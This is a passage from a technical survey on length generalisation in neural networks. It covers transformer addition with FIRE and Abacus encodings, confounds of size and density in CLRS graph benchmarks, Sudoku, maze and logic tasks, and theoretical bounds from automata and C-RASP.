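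The successful model used reversed digits, index hints and an encoding called FIRE. FIRE adds a learned amount to the attention between the current position i and an earlier position j:

b(i, j) = f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

where f is a small network and L and c are learned numbers. The distance i − j can't exceed i, so the fraction never goes above 1, however long the input is. The network f therefore never receives a value outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers also drew the position numbers at random from a range wider than the test needed, keeping them in order, so that large numbers already occurred in training.

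Every part of this recipe mattered:

- Without index hints, no encoding generalised to longer sums, and FIRE even did poorly on 40-digit sums of the kind it had trained on.
- In ordinary digit order, FIRE's accuracy declined beyond 60 digits.
- With the other three encodings, accuracy declined beyond 60 digits even with hints and reversed digits.
- Random position numbers helped FIRE but harmed another encoding.

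The basic transformer was the same throughout, so the gain came from the data format and the encoding. Making the model ten times larger didn't help consistently. A version with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right and beat one with 268 million.

How far the models extrapolated depended strongly on the longest training length. Models trained on up to 10 digits didn't extrapolate at all. Those trained on up to 20 digits reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100, the longest length tested. The extrapolation factor of 2.5 therefore applies to models trained on sums of up to 40 digits, not to the method in general.

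Errors in models without index hints confirm that aligning digits is the harder part of addition. After training on 10 digits, such models often failed on 11-digit sums because they added digits next to the ones they should have added. In the FIRE models, errors were about as common with a carry as without one, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that carries aren't a major obstacle. That conclusion covers only short carries, because random sums hardly ever contain the long ones that the Neural GPU failed on. Only about one in 2,300 random 100-digit sums has a carry that passes through five columns in a row.

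### The same recipe with different seeds

The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs. Zhou and colleagues gave all ten the same training data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. Every run had close to zero error on the training data and was perfect on sums of the training lengths, but accuracy on longer sums varied widely. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, describe the results as ranging from nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% accuracy at 90 digits.

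Results also varied with the order of the training data, even among models with the same starting weights. Zhou and colleagues found this by training 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders. Some starting weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single training run. Stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme parameters, reduced the variation only slightly.

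No test at the training length can tell these models apart, so a researcher has to test them on longer sums to find the good ones.

### Numbering the digits within each number

McLeish and colleagues moved the alignment information from the text into the positional encoding. Their Abacus embeddings encode each digit's position within its number, restarting the count at each new number. When numbers are written in reverse, all the units digits share one position vector, all the tens digits share the next, and so on. The embeddings serve the same purpose as index hints without making the text longer.

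The models were trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested on numbers of up to 100 digits, including sums of two numbers with different lengths. Accuracy is exact match, averaged over three runs rather than the best of ten. A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings solved 92.9% of the longer sums. Looping the layers and feeding the input into every layer again (recall) raised this to 99.1%. The encoding therefore accounts for most of the accuracy, and the architecture removes most of the remaining errors. Looping also helped without Abacus embeddings. Among models trained on 40-digit sums with other encodings, looped transformers were the most accurate on longer sums, with about a tenth of the parameters.

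The models could add numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length. This limit comes from their training, in which the position numbering started at a random value between 1 and 100 so that short numbers also used high position vectors. A sum of two 20-digit numbers can have 21 digits, which makes 120 the highest position in training. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't go beyond the positions it has trained, but a wider range of starting values would raise the limit.

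On sorting, Abacus embeddings did better than FIRE with longer numbers but worse with longer lists. After training on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, models with Abacus embeddings correctly sorted 68.6% of lists whose numbers had up to 30 digits, compared with 55.3% for FIRE. When the lists instead had up to 30 numbers, Abacus embeddings scored 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%. Abacus embeddings mark a digit's place within a number but not the number's place in the list. When both the numbers and the lists were longer, no combination of the two encodings got more than 5% right.

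In 2015, the Neural GPU added much longer numbers than McLeish and colleagues' model later did, so their belief that no learned system had added longer sequences is true only of transformers. The system that Papazov and colleagues published in 2026 added even longer numbers, up to 5,000 digits, though much of that gain comes from training data that showed every step of an expert procedure.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trains a standard transformer without expert steps. The model learns short problems, answers slightly longer ones, and trains on its own answers before moving on to the next length. Wrong answers can accumulate until the process collapses, which the paper calls an error avalanche. To prevent this, the method filters answers by length and keeps those on which a majority of models or attempts agree. The paper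 reports extreme length generalisation on arithmetic, string and maze tasks, and in some cases the length of problems the model could solve grew exponentially from round to round. By the end, the model has trained on many of the longer problems, though no one supplied the correct answers.

### What "unseen length" can mean

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that a transformer can learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training on longer inputs for related tasks. They trained a transformer to add numbers of up to 16 digits and to do two easier tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits. The easier tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur. A transformer trained only on ordinary addition failed beyond 16 digits. With the two extra tasks, the better runs could also add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, but accuracy remained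 low beyond 32. The researchers measured exact match on 1,024 examples and ran five seeds.

Addition didn't improve when the extra task was to copy the first number, in the same format and at the longer length, so longer inputs alone were not enough. Subtraction did help, as did similar pairs of tasks with strings and mazes. The mazes all used an 8 by 8 grid and varied in the number of connected nodes, so that larger mazes wouldn't introduce unfamiliar node names. Training on shortest paths in mazes of up to 64 nodes helped a model trace a search through mazes with more than the 32 nodes it had trained on for that task.

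The effect was strongest when the longer training length was no more than twice the shorter one. It also varied between seeds and fluctuated during training, even though the data stayed the same. The architecture didn't change either, so the gain comes from the choice of training tasks.

In these experiments, the model was trained on both parts of addition at 32 digits, so that length is unseen only in that the model was never trained on full addition there. The table shows that other studies also call a length unseen even though training or selection covered something at that length.

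| Study | Longest example of the task in training | What else reached further | Longest successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butoi and colleagues, second set | 40 symbols | Selection on strings of up to 80 symbols | 500 symbols, on some languages |
| Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | 102 different hint symbols, and position numbers beyond the test lengths | 100 digits |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | Position vectors up to 120 | 120 digits |
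| Cai and colleagues | 16 digits | Related tasks with up to 32 digits | 32 digits |

This doesn't invalidate the results, because a model that adds 100-digit numbers after training on 20 digits has still learned to repeat a step more often than any training example required. But in the last two rows, models generalise only as far as the additional coverage extends. A paper that makes a claim about an unseen length therefore needs to specify whether only the combination was new, or whether the positions, symbols and parts of the task were new too.

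Pretraining on ordinary text makes this harder to establish. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from successive stages of pretraining and trained each on short sums and small mazes. The later versions extrapolated further on both tasks. Before this training, the model could hardly add in the required format and had never seen the names of the maze nodes, so it hadn't simply learned these tasks during pretraining. Its pretraining text included long passages and computer code, and nobody has identified which of these made the difference.

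## When a larger instance differs in more than size

Bit strings are convenient for testing length generalisation, because a longer string has the same two symbols and follows the same rule at every position. Many other problems change in several ways as they grow. A larger graph may have more connections per node, and a larger Sudoku board has new symbols. If accuracy falls on the larger instances, any of these changes could be the cause. Knutson and colleagues deliberately changed the loops and starting points of mazes, but in many benchmarks such features change unintentionally with size.

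### Graphs that get denser as they grow

CLRS, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a benchmark of 30 classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths. It represents every task as a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some of them. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training set has 1,000 instances of 16 nodes each and the test set has 32 instances with four times as many nodes, 64 each.

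The generator usually decides at random, with the same probability p for every pair of nodes, whether an edge joins them. Each node in a graph of n nodes has n − 1 possible neighbours, so its average number of neighbours, or mean degree, is

p(n − 1)

In most of the tasks p is 0.5, which gives a mean degree of 7.5 at 16 nodes and 31.5 at 64.

The extra edges shorten the routes between nodes. Two nodes are more than two steps apart only if no edge joins them and none of the other n − 2 nodes is a neighbour of both. This happens with probability

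(1 − p)(1 − p²)ⁿ⁻²

In the 16-node graphs, 0.9% of node pairs are more than two steps apart, or about one pair per graph. In the 64-node graphs, the proportion is about nine in a billion. A breadth-first search, which advances one step per round, therefore needs more than two rounds to reach every node in up to 13% of the small graphs, but in fewer than one in a million of the large ones. Although the larger graphs have four times as many nodes, they require slightly fewer rounds on average. A network could therefore do well on them without computing for longer than it did in training.

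Depth-first search is one exception, because it visits the nodes one after another, so its horizon grows with the graph at any density. The density is also easy to correct. At 64 nodes, lowering p to 0.119 would keep the mean degree at 7.5, and about 36% of pairs would then be more than two steps apart.

Mahdavi and colleagues separated size from density by using regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. They trained a looped network, in which each node updates its state from its neighbours' states, on 100,000 graphs for each of nine algorithms. In the size test, the graphs grew from 16 nodes in training to 32 in testing, while every node kept four neighbours. In the density test, all graphs had 32 nodes, and the number of neighbours per node rose from four to eight. A combined test changed both. The table shows the percentage of test graphs on which the network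 gave the right answer for every node.

| Algorithm | Size only | Density only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 3.7 | 81.6 | 0.1 |
| Topological sort | 52.0 | 81.0 | 54.1 |
| Prim's algorithm | 53.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Mean of all nine | 50.8 | 57.8 | 45.2 |

Depth-first search failed mainly because of size. Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes, was hurt much more by density. In the combined test, which is closest to the original benchmark, both look like failures on larger graphs.

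The breadth-first results fit the calculation above. With four neighbours per node, two steps can reach at most 17 nodes including the start, so at least 15 of the 32 nodes are further away. With eight neighbours, two steps can reach all 32. The network made some errors on larger graphs of the same density but none on larger graphs that were also denser. However, the difference is only two points, with an uncertainty of about one.

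### Node numbers, training data and easy test graphs

Size also affects how CLRS numbers its nodes. Some algorithms depend on the order of the nodes, so the network receives the number (i − 1)/n for node i. The gap between neighbouring numbers is 1/16 in training and 1/64 in the test. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs and gave it the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph, whose numbers ran from 0 to about 0.25 rather than from 0 to nearly 1. The network failed even though it still had only 16 nodes to process, so size can't explain the failure.

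To reduce this effect, the researchers sometimes replaced the regular numbers in training with random ones in increasing order. Average accuracy on seven order-dependent tasks rose from 60.5% to 66.2%. The largest gain, from 26.6% to 47.9%, was on finding the run of numbers with the highest sum. Accuracy on one string-matching task stayed below 10% with or without this change.

A shortage of training data accounted for more of the original shortfall. Raising the number of training instances from 1,000 to 100,000, with no change to the network, increased the average score on the larger test instances from 60.9% to 69.2%. Better node numbers then added about two points, and a second type of network alongside the first added about three, bringing the final average to 74.3%.

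A high score on larger graphs can depend on their structure. One CLRS task is to find bridges, edges whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. The combined network scored 98.7% on it, but the bridges in the test graphs were mostly in chains hanging off the main part of the graph. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two well-connected halves. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the halves and was a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between the halves, so the first was not a bridge. The network classified the first edge correctly in both graphs for only seven pairs, or 0.7%, while guessing would give 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that it nearly always gave the same answer for both graphs and so got one of them wrong.

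Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) observed in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* that an algorithm often takes the same next step on many different inputs. They generated such inputs and trained a network to treat them alike, which improved results on the larger CLRS instances by up to a factor of three. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) instead changes the test by using sparse graphs. Each node in these graphs has few neighbours even when the graph is large, so routes generally lengthen as the graph grows. The benchmark covers four CLRS problems and two further algorithms, with several types of graph and sizes up to 100 times those in training. Separate results for each type of graph can show whether a network fails because the graph is larger or because its structure is unfamiliar.

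Numerical values can also leave the training range as graphs grow. If every edge has a length between 0 and 1, a route of three edges can't be longer than 3, but a route of 20 edges can be almost 20. A network may fail on the longer route because its training included no total that large. *Tropical Attention* (2025) therefore treats longer inputs, unfamiliar values and deliberately misleading inputs as three separate tests of whether a network has learned an algorithm.

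### New symbols on larger Sudoku boards

A Sudoku board needs as many symbols as it has cells along a side. The standard 9 by 9 board uses nine digits, and a 16 by 16 board needs seven more symbols. Each cell must also differ from every other cell in its row, column and block, which is 20 cells on a 9 by 9 board and 39 on a 16 by 16 board.

New symbols are an obstacle for two looped transformers from 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), because both learn a separate vector for each symbol. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) points out that after training on 9 by 9 boards, these models have no vector for a tenth symbol. Their output layers also produce one score per known symbol, so they can't output a 10 either. A 16 by 16 board therefore doesn't test their reasoning, because they can't run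 on it.

Freinschlag and colleagues designed a network without this limit. Its state has an entry for every combination of cell and symbol, and all the digits share one vector, which marks where a digit is present. In each layer, attention first compares cells with one another and then compares symbols. Finally, the same output layer scores every symbol in every cell. The result is symbol equivariance, which means that

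f(π(X)) = π(f(X))

where X is the puzzle, f is the network and π is any swap of symbols. Exchanging all the 1s and 4s in a puzzle exchanges them in the answer and changes nothing else. A tenth symbol only adds entries to the state and needs no new parameters.

The researchers trained the network on 9 by 9 boards and tested it on four sizes. The last two columns give its scores in per cent.

| Board | Symbols | Rivals per cell | Test boards | Boards solved | Empty cells right |
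|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 4 | 7 | 288 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| 9 by 9 | 9 | 20 | 422,786 | 93.7 | 97.6 |
| 16 by 16 | 16 | 39 | 216 | 0 | 52.0 |
| 25 by 25 | 25 | 64 | 42 | 0 | 31.5 |

The network solved none of the larger boards, so by exact match it did not generalise in length. It still got far more cells right than random guessing, which would get 6.25% right on a 16 by 16 board and 4% on a 25 by 25 board. Some of what it learned therefore transfers, but the symbol-equivariant design only lets the network attempt larger boards and was not enough to solve them. All the boards got the same 16 rounds of computation. On 9 by 9 boards, raising this to 128 increased the share solved from 93.7% to 98.8%, so the fixed limit may have reduced the network's performance on the larger ones.

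HRM and TRM can run on 4 by 4 boards because their vocabulary includes the digits 1 to 4, but they solved none of them, compared with 63.5% and 71.9% of the 9 by 9 boards, respectively. Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that the two models had not learned the rules of Sudoku. However, the models' positional encoding may explain part of this failure. Both models read the board as a single row of cells and use a one-dimensional encoding. The cell directly below another is nine places later on a 9 by 9 board but four places later on a 4 by 4 board. A model that has learned to look nine places ahead will compare the wrong cells on the smaller board, just as transformers picked the wrong digits in longer sums. The symbol-equivariant network avoids this problem by using a two-dimensional encoding, so comparing it with HRM and TRM doesn't isolate the effect of its treatment of symbols.

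### Benchmarks that keep the size fixed

HRM, TRM and similar models are usually compared on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard. Every Sudoku-Extreme board is 9 by 9 and every Maze-Hard maze is 30 by 30, in both training and testing, so these benchmarks measure how well a network solves new instances of the size it was trained on. The symbol-equivariant network solved 88.8% of the Maze-Hard test mazes, with its treatment of symbols relaxed because walls and start points aren't interchangeable. That result doesn't show how well it would solve a 31 by 31 maze. The long routes in Maze-Hard don't change this, because the training mazes have long routes too. Labovich's split of Sudoku puzzles by backtracks has the same limitation.

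*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) adds two tasks in which the test problems differ from the training problems. In the arithmetic task, a model is given three to eight numbers and the final result, and must fill in the missing operators. Training covers results from 0 to 101. The paper's own looped transformer solved 96.3% of new problems in that range and 71.2% of problems with results from 102 to 201. TRM fell much further, from 98.8% to 36.2%. The problems with larger results were not longer, so the drop comes from unfamiliar values. If longer problems had also produced larger results, the drop would have looked like a failure of length generalisation.

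### More steps on the same board

The other new task is Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A model receives a starting pattern and a number k, and must produce the pattern after k steps. Simulating the rule has a task horizon of k, regardless of board size.

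Shakhvalieva and colleagues generated 200,000 patterns on boards with sides of 2 to 17 cells, choosing width and height independently, and followed each pattern for at most 50 steps. They trained the model on the early steps of most patterns, then tested its predictions 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps beyond the last step it had seen for the same starting pattern. Another test used unseen starting patterns. They did not reserve larger boards for any test, so the tests measure extrapolation in the number of steps but not in board size.

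The table gives the percentage of patterns that one training run of their model got entirely right at its best checkpoint.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unseen steps within the training range | 66.0 |
| 1 step beyond | 65.9 |
| 2 steps beyond | 65.8 |
| 3 steps beyond | 65.4 |
| 10 steps beyond | 65.9 |
| Unseen starting patterns | 65.4 |

Ten extra steps did not measurably lower the model's accuracy. It got about a third of the patterns wrong in every test, so their difficulty is apparently unrelated to the extra steps. HRM and TRM got at most about 7% right within the training range, too little to draw any conclusion about how they extrapolate.

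The flat scores may also overstate how well the model extrapolates. The training limit differs between patterns. If the limit for one pattern was step 5, the hardest test asks for step 15, but the model may have practised 15 steps on many other patterns. Game of Life patterns also often die out or settle into shapes that stay still or repeat, after which further steps require little or no new computation. Reporting accuracy by k, separately for patterns that are still changing, would show whether the model had carried out more steps than in training.

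### Unseen maps and longer routes

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested a change of map separately from a change in route length, and found a large difference between the two. They trained an eight-layer transformer to write the shortest route between two places as a series of compass directions. The training map was a grid of 50 by 40 nodes with some connections blocked, and the training routes had at most 20 moves. The test maps shared no nodes with the training map and measured 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 nodes. Any valid shortest route counted as correct.

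On the unseen maps, the model found more than 90% of routes of up to 20 moves, including on a map with 25% more nodes than the training map, so moderately larger maps caused little difficulty. Longer routes were much harder. The model solved 77.4% of routes with 21 to 30 moves and 53.0% of those with 31 to 40, with nearly the same results on the training map as on the unseen ones.

A long route could fail simply because it contains more places to go wrong. To check this, the researchers split each long route into two halves, both within the training length, and asked for each half separately. The success rate can then be written as

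P(long) = P(long | both halves) × P(both halves) + P(long, not both halves)

where "both halves" means that the model solved each half on its own. For routes of 31 to 40 moves, the numbers are 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530. The model could solve both halves of about 80% of these routes, but in those cases it still failed on the whole route 41% of the time. Such failures make up 33 of the 47 percentage points lost. The main difficulty was therefore continuing for longer, and Tong, Ye and colleagues call it recursive instability.

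Unfamiliar positions are an unlikely explanation here. Before learning shortest routes, the model had trained on 10 million random walks, each much longer than any of its later training routes, so it had already handled long sequences. These walks also covered the test maps, so the model didn't have to learn their layout during the test. The maps were unseen only in that the model had never trained on shortest routes through them.

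The errors changed with length. Among failures on routes of 11 to 20 moves, 80% reached the goal by a valid route that was too long. Among those on routes of 41 to 50 moves, about half never reached the goal. Accepting any valid route raised the scores, but they still declined with length. Choosing the shortest of ten attempts didn't remove the decline either.

When routes of 32 or 34 moves made up about 1% of the training data, success on 30-move routes rose to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 moves made the results worse. The rise to nearly 90% isn't length generalisation, because the training data included routes longer than 30 moves.

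Researchers can also hold the apparent size of a map constant. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models that read images and text learn to navigate maps of up to 6 by 6 cells. Larger test maps also have longer solutions, up to 18 moves compared with 14 in training. To separate the effect of map size from that of solution length, the study places each small training map at a random position inside a 10 by 10 frame. The correct route stays the same, but the model sees the larger frame before it is tested on more distant goals. Longer solutions were still difficult, though writing out intermediate steps helped.

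When a language model reads grids as text, a larger grid also means a longer input. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) keeps 123 types of grid puzzle and varies only the range of grid sizes. When models were trained on small grids and tested on large ones, scores fell by 40 to 59 percentage points in three model families. In the opposite direction, scores fell by only 6 and 14 points in two of the families and rose by 11 in the third. Doubling a grid's side roughly quadruples the amount of text, so long inputs may explain part of the loss on large grids. The study does not separate the effect of input length from that of grid size.

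### Broader and deeper proofs

In logic, a short statement can need a very long proof. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) measures two ways a set of logic problems can grow. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, measured by how many basic true-or-false propositions each contains. Depth is the number of distinct states a proof passes through, including any wrong turns, so it is a form of task horizon.

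The PITA dataset contains more than 23 million statements with computer-checkable proofs in the Lean language, divided into four sets. Two sets are broad and relatively shallow, and the other two are narrow and deeper. One of the broad sets allows every kind of logical statement, while the other allows only statements built from "if … then". The deepest set uses variants of the pigeonhole principle, the principle that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. The length of these proofs can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons.

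The researchers trained language models on statements with proofs up to the median length in each set and tested them on those with longer proofs. Some models wrote out a proof before answering "true" or "false", and others answered directly. Writing a proof generally helped on the broad sets, especially in larger models. On the deep sets, models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole problems.

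Models that wrote proofs generally reached fewer wrong conclusions, but on deep problems they often failed to finish the proof and so never gave an answer. A correct final answer didn't guarantee a valid proof. Direct answers have only two possible values, so a model can do well by picking up on features of the statement without following the steps of a proof.

The four sets differ in the form of their statements as well as in breadth and depth, so PITA alone can't isolate the effect of either breadth or depth. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan therefore added a simpler task in which they could set the two independently. The task has B separate chains of D symbols each, and a small one-layer transformer must decide whether one symbol leads to another in the same chain. The transformer is trained on pairs up to a fixed distance apart and tested on pairs further apart.

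With the depth fixed at 30 symbols, the accuracy of direct answers on distant pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/B², while models that first listed a whole chain stayed accurate. Greater depth favoured direct answers instead. The greatest depth at which a model could still fit its training data grew in proportion to its width H for direct answers, but only to √H for models that listed the chain. The researchers attribute the slower growth to the longer text, which makes the relevant symbols harder to pick out. They don't claim that the same mechanism explains the PITA results, where unfinished proofs were a major problem.

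### Changing one quantity at a time

A test can identify the cause of a failure only if it changes one quantity at a time. For routes on a map, the test should first use larger maps with routes of the training length, then longer routes on maps of the training size, and only then increase both together. It should also report the task horizon as well as the size, because one can increase while the other decreases, as happens for breadth-first search in CLRS.

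Researchers cannot always change size alone. If a graph grows while each node keeps the same number of neighbours, routes generally get longer, and keeping them short requires more neighbours per node. Researchers can then test each change separately and in combination, as Mahdavi and colleagues did. In Sudoku, a larger board always needs more symbols, but a test on 9 by 9 boards with unfamiliar symbols could at least measure the effect of new symbols without a change of size.

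The horizon also depends on the algorithm, so reports need to name the algorithm used. In a large maze with a short route, the horizon is short for an algorithm that follows the route, but it can be much longer for dead-end filling, which has to fill every side branch.

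## What theory says about which tasks can extrapolate

Any test of length generalisation stops at some largest size, N. For any correct solution to the task, there is another function that gives the same answers up to size N and wrong answers beyond it. Both get a perfect score, so the score can't show which one a network has learned. For example, a network that solves every 512-bit string could still fail at 513 bits. A claim about all sizes therefore needs a restriction on what the network could have learned, and much of the theory of length generalisation is a search for restrictions that apply to real networks.

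*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* starts from a 1967 result by Gold. The result concerns a learner with a list of all candidate rules, ordered from simplest to most complex. The learner receives the correct answers for every input up to some length and picks the first rule that fits. Only finitely many rules come before the correct one, and each gives a wrong answer at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to rule them all out, the learner is right at every length.

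A length generalisation bound gives a training length that is sufficient for any rule of a given complexity, which Gold's argument does not. The paper proves that a computable bound exists exactly when a program can decide whether any two rules in the class are equivalent. Given a bound, the program can compare the two rules on all inputs up to that length. Conversely, a program that can decide equivalence can go through all pairs of rules up to a given complexity, find the shortest input on which each non-equivalent pair differs, and take the length of the longest of these inputs as the bound.

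### Automata with a known number of states

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It changes state as it reads each symbol, and it accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. Parity needs two states. If two automata with m and n states differ at all, they differ on some string of length at most m + n − 2, for the following reason:

1. Pool the states of both automata and divide them into an accepting group and a rejecting group.
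2. Split any group whose members move to different groups on the same next symbol, and repeat. States that separate within k rounds of splitting give different answers after at most k more symbols.
3. Each round adds at least one group, or the splitting stops for good. There are two groups at the start and can be at most m + n, so there are at most m + n − 2 rounds.

If the two starting states are still grouped together at the end, the automata agree on every string. For two-state automata, the bound is 2. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the seven strings of up to two letters over a and b. A two-state automaton that accepts the empty string, a, aa and bb but rejects b, ab and ba must track the parity of the b's.

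The hypothetical network that counts ones and looks up the answer in a table for counts from 0 to 32 is an automaton with 34 states, one for each count and one for anything higher. By the formula, it must differ from true parity on some string of at most 34 bits. If it always answers "odd" for higher counts, it is still right for strings with 33 ones, and the shortest string it gets wrong is 34 ones in a row. This is its only error among the 17 billion 34-bit strings, so a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss it. The test is conclusive only if it includes every string up to the length bound.

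The bound on states also has to be realistic. A classical recurrent network whose memory holds 100 numbers of 32 bits each could have up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, which makes the formula useless without evidence that the network uses only a few of them. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures, no program can decide whether two grammars are equivalent, so no computable bound exists.

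### The RASP-L conjecture

For transformers, researchers have looked for a restriction based on the programs that the architecture can easily represent. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used RASP-L, a restricted version of a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one layer, and there are no loops. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise in length under three conditions:

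- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Counting meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5. A program can find the two given numbers, look at the last number written, and either stop or write the next one. These steps are the same at any length. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100.

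The conjecture predicts that transformers will fail to extrapolate on parity. The usual method updates a running answer once per bit, which requires a loop, and the researchers could not write a short RASP-L program for the task. Ordinary transformers did fail on parity, but they extrapolated on both parity and addition once the researchers changed the format of the inputs and intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead trains looped transformers on tasks that a RASP-L program can solve by running repeatedly, including parity and addition.

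Failing to find a program doesn't prove that none exists, and RASP-L lacks the complete formal definition that such a proof would need. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions the link between short programs and easy learning, since a large transformer with random starting weights would probably mix many computations. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues present the conjecture as a predictive tool and don't claim that trained transformers contain the RASP-L program. Their main comparison used test inputs only 10 symbols longer than those in training.

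### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". The table shows how such a program checks whether the brackets in `)(` match.

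| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program accepts a string if, at the last position, the two kinds of bracket are equal in number and there have been no violations. It rejects this string because of the violation at position 3.

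C-RASP cannot express parity. It also cannot express finding the latest of several commands in a long string, a task that is trivial for a recurrent network. The researchers also showed that their framework excludes copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any length. Copying is too hard because, if the input is split in half, all the information that passes from the first half to the second must fit into a fixed number of counts. If each half has 1,000 symbols, each count takes about 10 bits, but reproducing an arbitrary binary string of that length takes 1,000 bits.

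Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner chooses a transformer that has room for n symbols, is correct on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and has a complexity penalty close to the minimum. The penalty rises with the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the parameters and the attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some threshold, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols. The proof resembles Gold's, because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms and longer inputs eliminate the wrong ones. Like Gold's, it doesn't show how large the threshold is.

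For tasks outside the class, the theorem shows that the learner can't succeed with a transformer of limited complexity, but it doesn't rule out correct answers at twice the training length.

### How well the predictions matched

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The results matched the predictions on eight algorithmic tasks. For example, transformers extrapolated on copying when no symbol appeared twice but failed when symbols could repeat. The researchers also tested 17 regular languages, the kind that finite automata can recognise. Transformers extrapolated on the 13 for which the researchers found C-RASP programs and failed on the other four, which they proved have no such program. They chose model settings partly by accuracy on strings of 51 to 100 symbols, so those lengths were not completely unseen.

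Knowing what a transformer can represent isn't enough to predict which tasks it will extrapolate on. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that all the tasks in the RASP-L study lie in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority-vote gates can solve. Transformers can in principle express all of those tasks, but they extrapolate on only some.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given regular language is in C-RASP. It can separate languages that look almost the same, such as the strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa and the strings made from ab and aabb. Only the first of these languages is in C-RASP, and transformers extrapolated very differently on the two.

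The difference is in what a program can learn about an unfinished block by counting. In the second language, the string has one more a than b after both a and aab. Another a may follow in the first case but not in the second, and counting can't distinguish them. The first language has a similar ambiguity between b and bba, but a program can resolve it by comparing how often the b's have outnumbered the a's by two with how often the counts have become equal again.

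The researchers then trained transformers without positional encodings on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training range for languages in C-RASP and collapsed soon after it for the others. For each language, they used the settings that did best on the longest test strings and reported the best of up to five seeds that reached perfect accuracy at the training lengths. The successes therefore show what a transformer can learn, but may overstate what it usually learns. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even under the most favourable settings.

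### How long the training inputs must be

The table gives the known bounds. The bounds for automata, grammars and the two restricted forms of C-RASP come from *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, and the rest come from Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues.

| Class | Measure of complexity | Training length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | Length of description | No computable bound |
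| C-RASP, one layer | Precision (largest constant), T | At most proportional to T² |
| C-RASP, two layers, without constant terms | Precision, T, and number of heads, K | T to a power proportional to K |
| C-RASP, two or more layers, unrestricted | Program size | No computable bound |
| C-RASP with positive coefficients only | Program size | Exponential |
| Transformers that round inside attention | Precision, width and depth | Exponential |

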